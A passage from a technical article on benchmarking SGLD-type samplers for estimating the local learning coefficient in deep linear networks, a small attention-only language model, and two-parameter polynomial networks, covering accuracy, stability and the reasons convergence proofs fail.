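| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate, with more scatter | Accurate, with less scatter |
| RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-like SGLD | At most slightly too high, with more scatter | Consistently too high, with less scatter |

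The two momentum samplers did best across both kinds of points. Their accuracy also suggests that the halved force in the published pseudocode is a misprint.

The underestimates from plain SGLD are probably due to slow exploration. For example, the loss u²v² has λ = ½ both at (1, 0) and at the crossing (0, 0). With nβ = 72,000 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the loss of a chain that starts at (1, 0) settles in about 350 steps, because the curvature across the valley there is 2. At (0, 0) the curvature is zero in every direction, and the loss stays tiny until both parameters have drifted away from zero, which takes about 130,000 steps. After 50,000 steps, the estimate from (0, 0) is still below 0.07, although an equilibrated chain with γ = 1 would give about 0.42.

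Special points are crossings of this kind, and they are even flatter in deeper networks. Momentum helps the chain leave them sooner. Larger steps should also help, but when Hitchcock and Hoogland tried them with plain SGLD, accuracy hardly improved and more runs failed.

They have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers overestimate the coefficient at generic points. One possibility is that the upward error from the step size and the downward error from incomplete exploration cancel at special points. Exploration is easier at generic points, so only the upward error would remain there. Each adaptive sampler used the same step size for both kinds of points, which is consistent with this explanation, but testing it would require a run with smaller steps and longer chains.

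These results are also more favourable than a user could expect, because Hitchcock and Hoogland chose each sampler's step size by comparing its estimates with the true values. Their large-scale tests covered only special points. No one can yet compute the exact LLC at generic points in a large network, so it is unknown whether the adaptive samplers would also perform best there.

### An attention head

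To test whether RMSProp-SGLD's advantage holds in a nonlinear model, Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a small language model with four attention layers and no other hidden layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. At checkpoints throughout training, they estimated the LLC of one head in the third layer, holding all other weights fixed. They used plain SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD with four step sizes between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³.

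With RMSProp-SGLD, the curves over training agreed better across step sizes, and the loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD runs ended in numerical errors. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, plain SGLD could instead return a plausible but wrong value.

The test measures stability, since nobody knows the true LLC of the head. Agreement across step sizes is evidence against errors from the step size or short chains. It doesn't rule out a bias that all the chains share, such as one caused by too strong a penalty or an inaccurate reference loss. The published curves cover only one head of one model.

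### Why the usual convergence proofs do not apply

Proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. One common condition ensures this by limiting how fast the gradient can change anywhere in parameter space. Another requires the squared gradient of the log posterior to be at most a constant times a function V with bounded second derivatives. V can grow at most quadratically, so the gradient can grow at most linearly.

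The loss of a deep linear network with N layers has degree 2N, so its gradient grows as the power 2N − 1. Both conditions therefore fail for two or more layers, which is also when degenerate minima appear. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a stronger result from 2011 that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

A short local run can still give accurate estimates, like those above, even if the chain would eventually diverge. For the loss w⁴ with nβ = 72,000 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the runaway overshooting starts only once |w| exceeds about 26. A typical displacement at equilibrium is 0.04, and the tempered density at 26 is lower than at the minimum by a factor of about e^(3.5 × 10¹⁰). A chain would eventually get there if it ran forever, but it will not in 50,000 steps. The failed runs in the benchmark more likely come from directions that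 are too stiff for the step size.

A useful theorem would therefore have to describe what a chain does near w* in a limited time, which Hitchcock and Hoogland regard as an open problem. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region might make the existing proofs work, but it wouldn't explain Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments, in which only a quadratic penalty restrains the chain. Other researchers have proposed variants of Langevin dynamics that avoid the divergence, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

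### Degeneracy that deep linear networks lack

The benchmark compares samplers at one temperature and with one statistic. It does not include a Metropolis-adjusted sampler, a line fit across temperatures, a variance estimator or a volume method. Many of these would be practical on the networks with up to 10,000 parameters, especially with fewer than a million examples. If two methods gave different results, the exact values at generic points would show which was right.

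Extending the comparison to a wider range of models would be harder. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) divides the input space into segments and reports that networks with ReLU units have the same learning coefficients as linear ones. This can't be true at every minimum, so Aoyagi's formula can't be assumed to give reference values for nonlinear networks. The earlier ReLU network with two inputs and five active units should have λ = 8. A linear network of the same shape has λ = 1.5, because its predictions depend on only three quantities, two slopes and an intercept.

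*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (August 2026) provides exact values for much more degenerate minima, but only in models with two parameters. Its test case is a network with a squaring activation function and the same 2×2 matrix in every layer. The matrix entries are simple polynomials in the two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂.

Sharing weights across layers lowers λ. If a linear network has one unit per layer and a separate weight for each layer, the loss near zero is the squared product of the weights, and λ = ½ at any depth. If N layers share one weight w, the loss is w^(2N) and λ = 1/(2N). Squaring the activations makes the minimum even flatter.

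| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Each estimate used five SGLD chains of 10,000 steps, with η = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. With activations that raise their input to the third or fourth power, the SGLD estimates were also too low in every case that completed, and the deepest of these networks caused numerical errors. For the five-layer network in the table, the exact calculation took 220 seconds, mostly to expand the polynomial, and the SGLD run took 581 seconds on different hardware.

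Most of the shortfall in the deeper networks probably comes from the fixed settings. In 10,000 steps of this size, a parameter with no force acting on it typically moves about 0.3, and θ₁ + θ₂ moves about 0.45. With five layers, the loss along that direction grows as the 62nd power of the displacement, so at 0.45 it is around 10⁻²² before any factor from the inputs. The chain rarely reaches a region where the loss is large enough to matter. Longer chains would get farther, but the penalty would then start to limit the displacement, so reducing the error might also require a weaker penalty. The paper notes that SGLD estimates are sensitive to such settings, which were not tuned for each network.

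The paper also suggests applying the algorithm to larger models by freezing all but two weights, which would give exact values for small slices of polynomial networks. Such slices could show whether a sampler works in very flat directions, but not whether it can handle millions of directions with different curvatures at once.
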